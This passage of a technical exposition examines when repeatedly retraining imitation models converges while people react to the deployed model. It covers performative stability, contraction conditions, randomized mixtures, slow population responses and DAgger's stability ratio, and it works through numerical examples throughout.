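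Similarly, when Perdomo and colleagues took a single gradient step per round instead of retraining fully, the process converged at low sensitivities even though none of the sensitivities they tried met the corresponding condition. The conditions are still needed for a general guarantee, because Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of them is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that retraining can quickly become unstable when the distribution map is not continuous, such as when people react abruptly.

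Neural networks cause a more basic problem. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing the network's behaviour. If the original weights give the lowest loss, so do the swapped ones, but a strongly convex loss cannot have two lowest points. A small change in the weights can also change behaviour a great deal. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the contraction proof to other ways of measuring distance, but these still measure distance between parameters, not behaviours.

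### Measuring distance between predictions

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) treats the data distribution as a function of the model's predictions. It measures the difference between models f and f′ by the average squared difference between their predictions, ‖f − f′‖², on the situations that arose before any deployment. With this measure, the loss has to be strongly convex only in the predictions. Squared error meets that requirement for any network, even when the loss is a complicated function of the weights.

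In return, they need a stricter form of sensitivity:

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε ‖f − f′‖².

The χ² divergence on the left averages the squared relative difference between the two probability densities. It is infinite if deploying one model produces records that could never occur under the other. The theorem therefore does not apply when a new version introduces an entirely new kind of situation or response.

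The analysis also requires that deployment not make familiar situations too rare. This condition holds with constant C if no situation becomes more than C times rarer than it was originally. Finally, the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction must never exceed some number M.

Under these assumptions, each retraining multiplies the difference between two models' predictions by at most

√(Cε) · M/γ.

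If this factor is below one, retraining converges to unique predictions, though many settings of the weights may produce them. This version of the theorem assumes that averaging any two models' predictions gives the predictions of another available model, which is usually false for a network of fixed size. For such networks, Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. If the network can approximate the correct predictions to within κ, and twice the factor is below one, retraining ends up in a neighbourhood of the stable predictions whose size is proportional to κ.

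Retraining can fail to converge if the stricter sensitivity condition is replaced with the weaker one, which uses earth mover's distance. Mofakhami and colleagues construct an example that meets only the weaker condition but satisfies the other assumptions. Each deployment moves all of the data to a single feature value, and retraining alternates between two models forever, however small ε is.

The theory was tested on credit data with a simulated population. The bank's model rejects an applicant with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the predicted risk on a scale from 0 to 1 − δ. A rejected applicant's easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, take new values from another applicant chosen at random. For this population, the factor is (1 − δ)/δ, or twice that for a network of fixed size. A larger δ makes rejection depend less on the prediction, which weakens the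 model's influence. The stronger requirement holds for δ above about 0.67. With a small two-layer network, retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as the theory predicts.

This experiment is encouraging for neural networks, but it gives little evidence about imitators that change how people respond. The researchers programmed the population's reaction, and applicants changed their features but not whether they would repay.

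The theorem is also hard to apply to log loss. The slope of log loss is 1/q, where q is the probability the model gave the observed action, so M is finite only if the imitator's probabilities never fall below some floor. With a floor of 1%, M is 100. Squared error avoids this problem, but the theorem still does not cover the running example. Over the range from 0.3 to 0.9, C = 1, ε ≈ 2.7, M = 0.9 and γ = 1, which gives a factor of about 1.5. The theorem is pessimistic here because it uses the steepest slope the loss could have.

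### A derivation for imitators

For the simplest kind of imitator, we can derive a condition for convergence from the properties of log loss. Suppose the model can represent any action probabilities in each situation, independently of those in other situations. Suppose also that every situation continues to arise whichever imitator is in use, and that the developers have unlimited data.

While imitator π is in use, let wₓ be the share of records from situation x, and let r(π) be the influenced demonstrator's policy. A new candidate π′ then has an expected log loss of

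Σₓ wₓ [ H(r(π)(x)) + KL(r(π)(x) ‖ π′(x)) ].

H is the entropy, the loss that remains even for a perfect prediction, and it does not depend on π′. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since every wₓ is positive, the loss is lowest when π′ matches r(π) in every situation. Retraining therefore returns the influenced demonstrator exactly:

πₜ₊₁ = r(πₜ).

Repeated retraining iterates the response map. The map no longer contains the shares wₓ, so they can change freely from round to round, provided no situation disappears. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studies a similar setting, in which the class of predictors is unrestricted and the frequencies of situations can shift arbitrarily, but not to or from zero. An imitator that acts over many steps can easily break this assumption, because its own actions determine which situations come next, so that case needs a parallel theorem.

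To find out when this process converges, take the largest difference between two policies in any situation, where the difference in a situation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Call this distance d. If there is a number L below one such that

d(r(π), r(π′)) ≤ L · d(π, π′)

for all imitators π and π′, the response map is a contraction. By Banach's theorem, retraining then converges to a unique stable imitator, and its distance from that imitator after t rounds is at most Lᵗ times the original distance. Neither γ nor β appears, and it does not matter how the model stores its policy.

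In the running example, r(q) − r(q′) = 0.6(q − q′), so L is 0.6. Retraining converges to the same 75% from any starting point. An imitator that at first always suggested A would go from 100% to 90%, 84% and 80.4% in its first three retrainings, and would approach 75% from above. The share of unassisted people who choose A, 50%, does not appear in the response map, so the original human data does not affect the limit.

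The experiment described in the previous section would estimate the sensitivity L. The ratios calculated there from existing studies were all below one, but they are only lower bounds. Measuring one situation at a time may also be misleading. If people's replies to complaints shift by 0.3 for each unit of change in the imitator's replies to complaints, and by another 0.3 for each unit of change in its replies to invoices, the two influences add up to 0.6.

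### Retraining with limited data

Real retraining only approximates the response map, because the data are finite and the model is imperfect. If each new imitator misses r(π) by at most η, the errors build up only to a limit, and the imitator eventually stays within about η/(1 − L) of the stable point. With L = 0.6, errors of up to two points per round could keep the imitator five points away.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for finite samples. If the sensitivity is below γ/(2β), half the original limit, then with high probability retraining gets within δ of the stable point and stays there. The number of records needed per round grows like (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. Their credit data had ten features, so halving δ would multiply the required records by 2¹¹, or 2,048. This is the worst case for learning an entire distribution,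 and simple problems need far fewer records. In the running example, with 1,000 choices per round, the imitator would fluctuate around 75% with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

Averaging can reduce such fluctuations. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* analyses a method that discards the early models, which still depend on the starting point, and averages the later ones.

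Developers can also choose how much data to collect before each release. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, even updating the model after every record converges when ε is below γ/β, though more slowly than full retraining. Collecting more data before each release reduces the number of releases but increases the total number of records needed. Frequent updates work well when the model has little influence on the data, but longer waits are better when its influence is strong.

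### Training on data from earlier rounds

Developers often keep the data from previous versions of a model. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies whether training on this older data helps. The method fits each new model to a weighted mix of the data from several rounds. It has the same stable points as ordinary retraining.

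Khorsandi and colleagues first improve the theorem of Mofakhami and colleagues by measuring the difference between two models on the data that one of them induces. This removes C from the factor, leaving √ε · M/γ. Ordinary retraining converges if this factor is below one. An equal mix of the last two rounds converges if the factor is below 2/√3 (about 1.155), provided that deployment hardly changes which situations arise. They also tried the same proof with averages over more rounds, but two rounds gave the best guarantee.

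They also show that, under either set of assumptions, there are problems where ordinary retraining converges no faster than the theorems guarantee. Mixing in older data can help with some of these, but there are limits. Under the assumptions of Perdomo and colleagues, there is a problem where no mix can reduce the factor below half of εβ/γ. Under the prediction-based assumptions, the corresponding limit is about 42% of √ε · M/γ. In these hard cases, each deployment reveals only one new dimension of the population's reaction, and reweighting old data cannot supply the dimensions not yet revealed.

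Older data do not always speed up retraining, even when they widen the guarantee. The table shows two linear response maps, both with a sensitivity of 0.6. People move towards the imitator in one, as in the running example, and away from it in the other. Each process starts 25 points from its stable point.

| Times retrained | Latest data only, either population | Mix of last two rounds, people move towards imitator | Mix of last two rounds, people move away |
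|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

When people move away from the imitator, ordinary retraining overshoots the stable point on alternating sides, and averaging cancels much of the overshoot. There is no overshoot to cancel when people follow the imitator, so the older data only slow convergence. In the experiments with writing assistants and chatbots, people mostly moved towards the model, so developers of such imitators should probably expect distances closer to those in the second column.

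Khorsandi and colleagues tested their method on the same kind of simulated credit population, with δ = 0.55, and averaged the results over 500 runs. They measured how much a model's loss changed when the population reacted to its deployment. This shift fell by nearly half when they used two rounds of data instead of one, with the largest reduction early on. Longer windows, which include more rounds, reduced it further, but by less each time, while computing time and memory grew in proportion to the window. After 50 rounds, all versions had reached roughly the same loss, although those with longer windows sometimes did worse before then. Longer windows also reduced the shift in a second simulation, in which two ride-share firms repeatedly set prices in 11 parts of Boston. In that simulation, a higher price lowers demand, which leads the firm to set a lower price next time, and averaging can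 correct this overshoot.

A smaller shift in loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model is closer to the stable point, because a model that changes less also moves the data less. In the running example, the second retraining takes the imitator from 60% to 66% with only the latest data, and from 60% to 63% with the mix. The mix causes a smaller shift but leaves the imitator further from the stable point of 75%.

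Data from unassisted people have a different effect because no deployed imitator influenced them. If developers permanently reserved 20% of the training mix for such data, the imitator in the running example would settle at choosing A 65.4% of the time. Its users would choose A 69.2% of the time and unassisted people 50%, so the imitator would match neither group.

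## What if people react strongly, abruptly or slowly?

Retraining settles in the running example because people move only 0.6 points for each point the imitator moves, and do so smoothly and immediately. Real people may overreact, switch suddenly or take months to change their habits.

### Strong reactions

Suppose people want to avoid sounding like the imitator, and choose A with probability 1.25 − 1.5q, where q is the probability that the imitator suggests A. If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the probability is 0 or 1 respectively. When the imitator suggests A half the time, people also choose A half the time, so 50% is a stable point. But if the first imitator suggests A 60% of the time, repeated retraining changes that to 35%, then 72.5%, 16.3% and 100%. After that, it alternates between 0% and 100%.

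Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists whenever the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within a closed and bounded range, but developers still have to find it. In this example, they could move the imitator only halfway towards the new data each time, which would take it from 60% to 47.5%, 50.6% and 49.8%. They could also use bisection. If people choose A more often than the imitator suggests it, there is a stable point above the imitator's current rate. Otherwise, there is one at or below that rate. Each deployment therefore halves the range left to search.

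With many parameters, there may be no practical way to search. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* proves that finding a stable point is then PPAD-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also find Nash equilibria in arbitrary games, and computer scientists doubt that any fast method can. The result covers approximate stability too. Let δ be the accuracy, so that the slope of the loss at the chosen model promises an improvement of at most δ from switching to any other model. The problem is hard even for populations where the factor εβ/γ is at most

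1 + δ/0.0147.

For δ = 0.001, this is about 1.07, so the hard cases begin just above the point where the convergence theorem stops applying. They include problems with squared loss and a population that reacts linearly to the model.

In one of the paper's constructions, people respond to a model θ with (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), where λ is small and T is a map whose fixed points are very hard to find. These people almost copy the model, so their sensitivity is barely above 1. With squared loss, retraining returns their response exactly, so the stable points are the fixed points of T and are just as hard to find. Any method that learns about such people only by deploying models and retraining needs a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Faster computers would not help, because the delay comes from waiting for people to react.

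The problem also stays tractable when the factor is slightly above 1. The paper gives an efficient method for accuracy δ when the factor exceeds 1 by no more than about δ⁴. It also cites a slower method by Diakonikolas that works when the excess is proportional to δ, so the hardness result cannot extend to much smaller factors.

All of this concerns the worst case, and nobody has shown that real users resemble it. If people's behaviour in each situation depended only on what the imitator does in that situation, developers could use the same few deployments to run a separate bisection for every two-action situation. The hard cases arise only when people's behaviour in one situation depends in complicated ways on what the imitator does in others.

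### Abrupt reactions

Bisection can find a stable point only if one exists. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example with no stable point. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. Everyone does 1 if θ is at most one half and 0 if it is higher.

If the developers deploy a model with θ ≤ 1/2, all their new data are 1s and retraining returns θ = 1. If they deploy one with θ > 1/2, all the data are 0s and retraining returns θ = 0. Retraining never returns the model that was deployed, so it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The 1954 argument that some forecast must come true fails here because the graph of people's response jumps over the diagonal without touching it. If the developers move only halfway to the retrained model each time, the model still ends up alternating, but between 1/3 and 2/3. The performative optimum is θ = 1/2, with a loss of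 1/4, even though everyone who faces that model does 1.

Abrupt reactions occur when someone acts on a prediction only if it crosses a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* cites evidence from Wisconsin, where schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level, and the graduation rate jumps at that level. A writer who drops a phrase as soon as it seems machine-made would react similarly to an imitator.

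The learner can also cause the jump. Suppose 49% of people choose A when the imitator always suggests it, and 51% do when it never does. An imitator that copies only the majority's choice would alternate forever between always and never suggesting A, although people hardly react to it. An imitator trained with log loss would settle at suggesting A 50% of the time.

### Randomizing over models

If no single model is stable, developers can choose at random among several. A mixture μ is stable to within δ if

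E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[DPR(θ, θ′)] + δ,

where E is the average over models θ drawn from μ. In other words, if developers pool the data from all the models in the mixture, no single model fits the pooled data better than the deployed models did by more than δ.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows how to find such a mixture for any distribution map, however strongly or abruptly people react. The method comes from online learning, where a learner picks a model θₜ in each round t and then sees a data point zₜ. After T rounds, its *regret* is

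Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; θ),

the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the regret growing more slowly than T on any sequence of data, so the average regret per round shrinks to zero. The theorem says that if developers run such an algorithm and then choose uniformly at random among its T models, the mixture is stable to within Regret/T.

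The proof compares any rival model θ* with the learner's model θₜ in each round, measuring both the rival's expected advantage on data from D(θₜ) and its actual advantage on the data point zₜ. The learner chose θₜ before zₜ arrived, so the difference between these two advantages has an expected value of zero. The running total of the differences is therefore a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets, and its expected value is also zero. On average, then, the rival's expected advantage equals its actual advantage, which cannot exceed Regret/T. The proof needs no assumption about D, because online learning algorithms must already handle an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data.

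The guarantee is an average over the random data. A version that holds with high probability adds a term that shrinks like 1/√T. How fast the regret shrinks depends on the loss:

| Loss | Algorithm | Gap after T rounds shrinks like |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent | 1/√T |
| Strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient descent | (log T)/T |
| Log loss or squared loss for linear models with d parameters | Online Newton step | d(log T)/T |

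Unlike the original convergence theorem, the results for log loss and squared loss do not need a regularizer. They still assume bounded parameters and gradients, and these bounds keep the imitator's probabilities away from zero.

In this kind of retraining, unlike the ordinary kind, developers fit each model to all the data since the first deployment, and at the end they choose at random among all the models instead of keeping the latest. In the threshold example, starting from a prediction of one half, this gives the following sequence.

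| Times retrained | Model predicts | People then do | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 99 | 0.505 | 0 | 0.26 |

After n retrainings, the prediction is 1/2 if n is even and 1/2 + 1/(2n) if n is odd. In the paper's printed formula, the predictions approach one half from below, which would require people to do 0 when the prediction is exactly one half. Across the first 100 models, half the data are 1s and half are 0s. The best single model for these data predicts one half and has a loss of 0.25, while the deployed models have an average loss of 0.268. The mixture is therefore stable to within 0.018, which is inside the theorem's limit of 0.056.

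Using all past data slows convergence when people follow the imitator, as mixing two rounds of data does. In the running example, it would take about 1,150 rounds instead of seven to get within one point of the stable point.

The theorem also extends to several companies whose models influence the same people. Earlier convergence results required the square root of the sum of the companies' squared factors to be below 1, a condition that fails for three companies with factors of 0.6 each. Even then, if each company runs a no-regret algorithm, the mixture over their joint history is stable.

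### Fewer deployments

A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of records a day but release only a few dozen models a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore counts deployments instead of records.

In the threshold example, developers can use bisection to find a nearly stable mixture with six models. They deploy 1/2 and see 1s, so they try 3/4. They then see 0s, so they try 5/8, then 9/16, and so on down to 33/64. An equal mixture of 1/2 and 33/64 is stable to within 0.01. Retraining on all past data takes nearly 200 models to do as well.

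Farina and Perdomo extend this idea to many parameters. Their method deploys a model from inside the region still under consideration and collects a batch of data. The average gradient on that batch shows which way the loss rises, and the method cuts away that side of the region. Once the region is small enough, the method computes suitable weights for the models already tried, without further deployments. With a convex loss and d parameters, the number of deployments grows roughly like d log(1/δ). They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required.

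This greatly reduces the number of rounds when d is small. But for an imitator with millions of parameters, d log(1/δ) is also in the millions. The number of rounds for gradient descent grows like 1/δ² and doesn't depend directly on d, so gradient descent may be the better choice when moderate accuracy is enough.

Both approaches require a convex loss, but a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least 1/4. Even with a convex loss, exact stability may be impossible. In the threshold example, mixtures can get arbitrarily close to stability but never reach it.

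Developers can sometimes replace the mixture with a single model. If the loss is strongly convex and smooth and εβ/γ is at most 1, the average of the parameters in the mixture is itself a stable model, to the same accuracy. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. It also helps just below 1, because the number of deployments doesn't grow as the ratio approaches 1. But the mixture has to meet a stronger condition, which Farina and Perdomo call EVI-stability. If we estimate improvement from the slope of the loss, moving every model in the mixture to any one rival must give an average improvement of at most δ. Given enough data, their method finds mixtures that meet this condition, but other stable mixtures may not.

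### What a stable mixture means for an imitator

The models near the end of the threshold sequence all predict about one half, but the people responding to any one model all do the same thing. Each model's squared error stays near 1/4, even though predicting 0 or 1, whichever matches those people's behavior, would fit them exactly. The mixture counts as stable only because alternatives are judged on the pooled data from all the models, and no single prediction can fit both the people who do 0 and those who do 1. Mixture stability therefore does not bound each model's imitation error.

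We can work out what it does bound. For a single situation, let r(π) be people's action probabilities under imitator π, and let r̄ be the average of r(π) over the mixture. Under log loss, if r̄ is among the available models, it is the best rival on the pooled data, and so

average of KL(r(π) ‖ π) = average of KL(r(π) ‖ r̄) + stability gap.

The left-hand side is the average imitation error. The first term on the right measures how much people's behaviour varies between models. For squared error, the equation is the same except that this term is replaced by the variance of people's behaviour. In the threshold example, half the models lead everyone to do 1 and half lead everyone to do 0, so the variance is 1/4. A stable mixture guarantees accurate imitation on average only if people behave nearly the same way under all of its models.

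This problem can arise even when people react mildly. Farina and Perdomo use an example that amounts to people choosing A two thirds as often as the imitator suggests it. Ordinary retraining converges to an imitator that never suggests A, which matches its users perfectly. But a mixture that uses this imitator with probability 1/4 and one that always suggests A with probability 3/4 is also exactly stable. Most users of the mixture get the imitator that always suggests A, but they choose A only two thirds of the time. Averaging the two models doesn't fix this, because an imitator that suggests A 75% of the time leads people to choose it 50% of the time. The mixture fails the stronger condition, so the result about averages doesn't apply.

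Pooled data can hide the error completely. In the threshold example, an imitator that did 1 with the predicted probability would do 1 about half the time, and so would its users as a group. Developers who compared only these totals would conclude that the imitation was nearly perfect. To find the error, they would have to record which model each person had.

Randomizing also depends on people responding to the particular model they get. This makes sense if each model displays a prediction, or if each person keeps the same imitator for a long time. If an email program instead drew a new imitator for every suggestion, users would see only the average rate of suggestions. The mixture would be a single imitator to them, so randomizing would not solve the developers' original problem.

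### Slow reactions

So far, people have always finished adjusting before the next retraining. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption and let the data depend on the history of deployed models. One rule they study is

Dₜ = (1 − α) Dₜ₋₁ + α D(θₜ).

We can read this as a population in which a share α of people adjust to the current model in each round while the rest behave as before. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a point is now stable only if people have stopped adapting and the deployed model is the best one for their current behaviour. Under this rule, the stable point in the running example is still 75%.

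The imitator takes longer to approach the stable point when people react slowly. If a fifth of people adjust in each round and the developers retrain every time, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by 0.92 instead of 0.6. Coming within one point then takes 39 rounds instead of seven. The first retraining moves the imitator by only two points, from 50% to 52%, so its developers could easily conclude that it has almost settled when it is still 23 points from the stable point.

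A short experiment would mislead them in the same way. If they compared versions that suggest A 40% and 60% of the time, the two groups of users would differ by only 2.4 points after one round, and they would estimate a sensitivity of 0.12 instead of 0.6.

When people overreact, retraining works better if their habits change slowly. With α = 0.2, the people who chose A with probability 1.25 − 1.5q no longer make retraining cycle. Instead, each round halves the imitator's distance from 50%. In the threshold example, only a fifth of people switch in each round, so retraining on the latest data ends up alternating between 44.4% and 55.6% instead of 0% and 100%. The imitator is then about 11 points off the people it faces, a much closer match than any model in the stable mixture achieved.

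Real populations may not follow such a simple rule. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj point out that some groups learn about a new model sooner than others, so the data can keep shifting while the model stays the same. In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) consider people whose data depends partly on their past data, as with a loan applicant who needs months to build up a credit history. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the model's accuracy for each group changes the mix of groups in the population. An imitator's data could shift this way without any user changing their habits, for example if people it imitates badly stop using it.

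*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* covers strong, abrupt and slow reactions, because its theorem for slow reactions allows the data to depend on past models in any way. If developers run a no-regret algorithm, on average no single model would have fitted the data that arose much better than the deployed models did. But this comparison holds the data fixed, so it doesn't account for how people would have behaved if the developers had used that single model from the start. The theorem also allows people's behaviour to keep changing forever.

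Slow habits also make it harder to find out how people behave without an imitator. Suppose the developers in the running example switch theirs off at the stable point, and people return to their old habits at the same rate, a fifth of them in each round. The share who choose A would be 70% after one round and still 58% after five, compared with 50% before anyone used the imitator. Developers who measured the share too soon would mistake a habit the imitator had created for people's unassisted behaviour.

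## What changes when the imitator acts over many steps?

An imitator that acts many times in a row affects which situations it faces next, as the driving model in the first section did when it drifted towards the edge of the road. This happens even if the demonstrator never changes.

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before anyone had named performative prediction, and they found nearly the same convergence condition. They mostly assumed a fixed demonstrator, but we can extend their analysis to one who reacts to the imitator.

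### Training on the imitator's own situations

The standard remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2019) explains that the developers first run the current imitator and record the situations it reaches. The demonstrator then gives each situation a *label*, the action they would have taken there. The developers add these labels to the data from all earlier rounds, fit a new imitator to all the data, and run it to start the next round.

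DAgger is an example of retraining on all past data, which has low regret when the loss is strongly convex. On average, its imitators therefore do about as well as the best single imitator for all the data collected. Lee and colleagues point out that this can be a poor standard, because the data may be full of situations that only the early, clumsy imitators ever reached. A self-driving car could also meet the standard by following lanes well while handling near-collisions badly. They recommend a stricter measure called *dynamic regret*,

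Σ [DPR(θₙ, θₙ) − min over u of DPR(θₙ, u)],

which compares each imitator with the best one for its own situations. As before, DPR(θ, u) is the loss of imitator u on the data that imitator θ brings about. If the average per round shrinks to zero, the imitators are nearly stable in most rounds.

Another drawback of the original analysis of DAgger is that it guarantees only that at least one imitator in the sequence is good. To find it, developers have to store all of them and test them on fresh data, or collect a great deal of data in every round. Many use the last imitator instead, since it has had the most training data. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, investigated whether the last one is good.

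### The stability ratio

Value aggregation is a family of methods that includes DAgger. In its general form, the loss is how much an action would add to the total penalty for the task if the demonstrator took over immediately afterwards, rather than how far the action is from the demonstrator's. Cheng and Boots found that how well the last imitator performs depends on two constants.

The first, α, is the strong convexity of the training loss. The second, β, measures how much the deployed imitator affects the next round of training. Let g_θ(u) again be the average gradient at parameters u on the data that θ brings about. Then for all θ, φ and u,

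‖g_θ(u) − g_φ(u)‖ ≤ β ‖θ − φ‖.

This β already includes the sensitivity of the data, so it corresponds to the product εβ in the 2020 theorem, and α corresponds to γ. The ratio ρ = β/α, published two years before that theorem, is thus the counterpart of εβ/γ.

Cheng and Boots use a two-step task to show what can go wrong. A vehicle starts at position 0, and a first move of x takes it to position kx. At the second step, the demonstrator's action always equals the vehicle's position. The imitator cannot take the position into account, so it makes the same move x at both steps. The loss is the squared difference between the imitator's second move and the demonstrator's action, which is (k − 1)²x². An imitator with x = 0 is perfect, because the vehicle stays at 0, where the demonstrator would not move either.

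Here ρ is equal to k. Suppose k is 10 and the first imitator has x = 1.

| Round | Imitator's move | Position and label | Average of all labels so far | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 81 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 55 | 8,100 |
| 3 | 55 | 550 | 220 | 245,025 |
| 4 | 220 | 2,200 | 715 | 3,920,400 |

The average in each row is the best fit to the data, so it becomes the next imitator's move. Every retraining makes the imitator worse, even though a perfect imitator is available and the demonstrator follows the same rule throughout. Starting closer to zero only delays the problem. Cheng and Boots start away from zero to represent the small numerical errors of any real computation.

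The cause is a combination of sensitive situations and an imitator that cannot represent the demonstrator's rule. If the imitator could use its position as an input, it would learn the rule from the first round of data and copy the demonstrator perfectly from then on, whatever the value of k. As argued in the first section, a change in situations alone does no lasting harm under realizability.

When ρ is below 1, DAgger's imitators converge. The last imitator's excess loss, compared with the best imitator for the same situations, is at most

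c · N^(2(ρ − 1)),

where N is the number of rounds and c = (ρM)² e^(2(1 − ρ)) / (2α), with M the steepest slope of the loss. With ρ = 0.5, the bound shrinks like 1/N, so ten times as many rounds reduce it by a factor of ten. With ρ = 0.9, it shrinks like 1/N^0.2, and the same reduction takes 100,000 times as many rounds. The next table gives the bound as a percentage of c.

| Rounds | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1.1 |
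|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 63% | 158% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% | 251% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 25% | 398% |

The two-step task shows that no better rate is possible in general, since its loss changes at this rate.

Much of the delay comes from keeping old data. If k is 0.9 and the developers retrain on only the latest data, each round multiplies x by 0.9, and the loss falls to a tenth of its original value after 11 retrainings. DAgger, which keeps the old data, needs more than 50,000. Old data is still useful in practice, because these calculations assume unlimited data in every round and real developers need as many records as they can get. Cheng and Boots also analyse finite samples, and find that if each round supplies m records, an error of order 1/m remains however long the process runs. The error disappears if the developers collect more records in each successive round.

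### Restoring stability

If ρ is above 1, developers can try to lower it by changing who acts during data collection and what the imitator trains on. They cannot easily change how strongly the situations depend on the imitator's actions.

One option is to have the demonstrator act with probability q at each step and the imitator act otherwise, so that the situations depend less on the imitator. In the two-step task with k = 10, the vehicle then stays at 0 with probability q, which lowers the ratio to 10(1 − q). The ratio falls below 1 only if the demonstrator makes more than nine in ten of the first moves.

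For a task of H steps, Cheng and Boots prove that mixing lowers the ratio to at most (1 − q^H)ρ. Even when ρ is only 1.25, guaranteeing convergence requires q above 85% for a ten-step task and above 98% for a hundred-step one. The imitator also trains on situations that arise when the demonstrator is mostly in control, but it will meet different ones when it acts alone. This raises the bound on its loss by 2B · min(1, Hq), where B is the largest possible average loss. In both examples, Hq is well above 1, so the bound rises by the full 2B and becomes uninformative. Ross and colleagues originally suggested reducing q quickly from round to round, but then the stabilizing effect also fades.

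Another option is to add a regularizer with weight λ. If the regularizer curves as strongly as the loss does, the ratio falls to ρ/(1 + λ), so any λ above ρ − 1 brings it below 1. But the bound on the last imitator's loss grows by a factor of about 1 + λ. This tradeoff is much better than mixing's if some imitator in the class fits the demonstrator well, because a small loss multiplied by two or three is still small.

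The regularizer can simply be extra data from the demonstrator acting alone. In the two-step task, such data show the demonstrator staying at 0, and with k = 10 they need more than nine times the weight of the data from the imitator's runs. The cost can also be lower than with other regularizers. Suppose that an imitator's loss in its own situations is never more than C times its loss in the demonstrator's. The factor 1 + λ then improves to

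(1 + λ) / (1 + λ/C),

which for C above 1 stays below C however large λ is. With λ = 9 and C = 2, it is 1.8 instead of 10.

Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the regularizer during training. They report that it significantly reduced dynamic regret in simulations of locomotion and of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

All of these methods assume that the demonstrator stays the same. Labels from different rounds then come from the same policy, so extra data conflict with the rest only to the extent that the imitator is too simple to fit both. If the imitator influences the demonstrator, the data conflict even if the imitator can represent anything. Anchoring the imitator to records of unassisted people still stabilizes retraining, but it also moves the stable point, as a permanent share of such data did in the running example.

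### Stable imitators as equilibria

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2019) turned these results into a general theory in *Online Learning with Continuous Variations*. In ordinary online learning, an opponent may respond to each of the learner's decisions with any loss function. *Continuous online learning* assumes that the same decision always gets the same loss function, and that the gradient of that function changes continuously with the decision. Performative prediction also makes the first assumption, through its distribution map.

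The main theorem says that driving the average dynamic regret to zero is equivalent to solving an equilibrium problem, which is to find a θ* such that

DPR(θ*, u) ≥ DPR(θ*, θ*) for every available u.

This is the definition of a performatively stable point. When ρ is below 1, retraining on the latest data is a contraction with factor ρ and converges to the only such point. When ρ is exactly 1, an averaging method known since 1953 still works. Above 1, Cheng and colleagues knew of no efficient method, and they showed that a general one would solve every problem in the class PPAD. The hardness result for performative prediction in the previous section, which appeared seven years later, locates the boundary much more precisely.

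Lee, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) applied the theory to imitation in *Continuous Online Learning and New Insights to Online Imitation Learning*. They proved that an imitator that takes one small gradient step per round also converges whenever ρ is below 1. Earlier proofs had required a smaller ratio and a better-conditioned loss.

A ratio above 1 doesn't always lead to trouble, because it measures how strongly the deployed imitator affects training but not in which direction. If k is −10 in the two-step task, the ratio is still 10. Starting from x = 1, DAgger's next imitators have x = −10, 45, −120, 210 and −252. The values then shrink, and the twelfth imitator has x = 0 exactly. Each imitator leads to labels on the opposite side of zero from its own x, so the old data cancel the overshoot. Cheng and colleagues note more generally that their condition on the ratio is sufficient but not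 necessary for a well-behaved problem.

Low dynamic regret doesn't prove that the imitation is good either. Suppose k is 10 and the software limits x to values between −1,000 and 1,000. An imitator with x = 1,000 reaches position 10,000, where the demonstrator's label is also 10,000. The closest value the software allows is 1,000, so retraining returns the same imitator. This imitator is stable and adds nothing to dynamic regret, but its loss is 81 million.

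Cheng and colleagues also consider losses that change for reasons unrelated to the learner. Let aₙ be the size of this outside change in round n, measured by its effect on the gradient. Then the best fit moves, from one round to the next, by at most

ρ · (the deployed model's last change) + aₙ/α.

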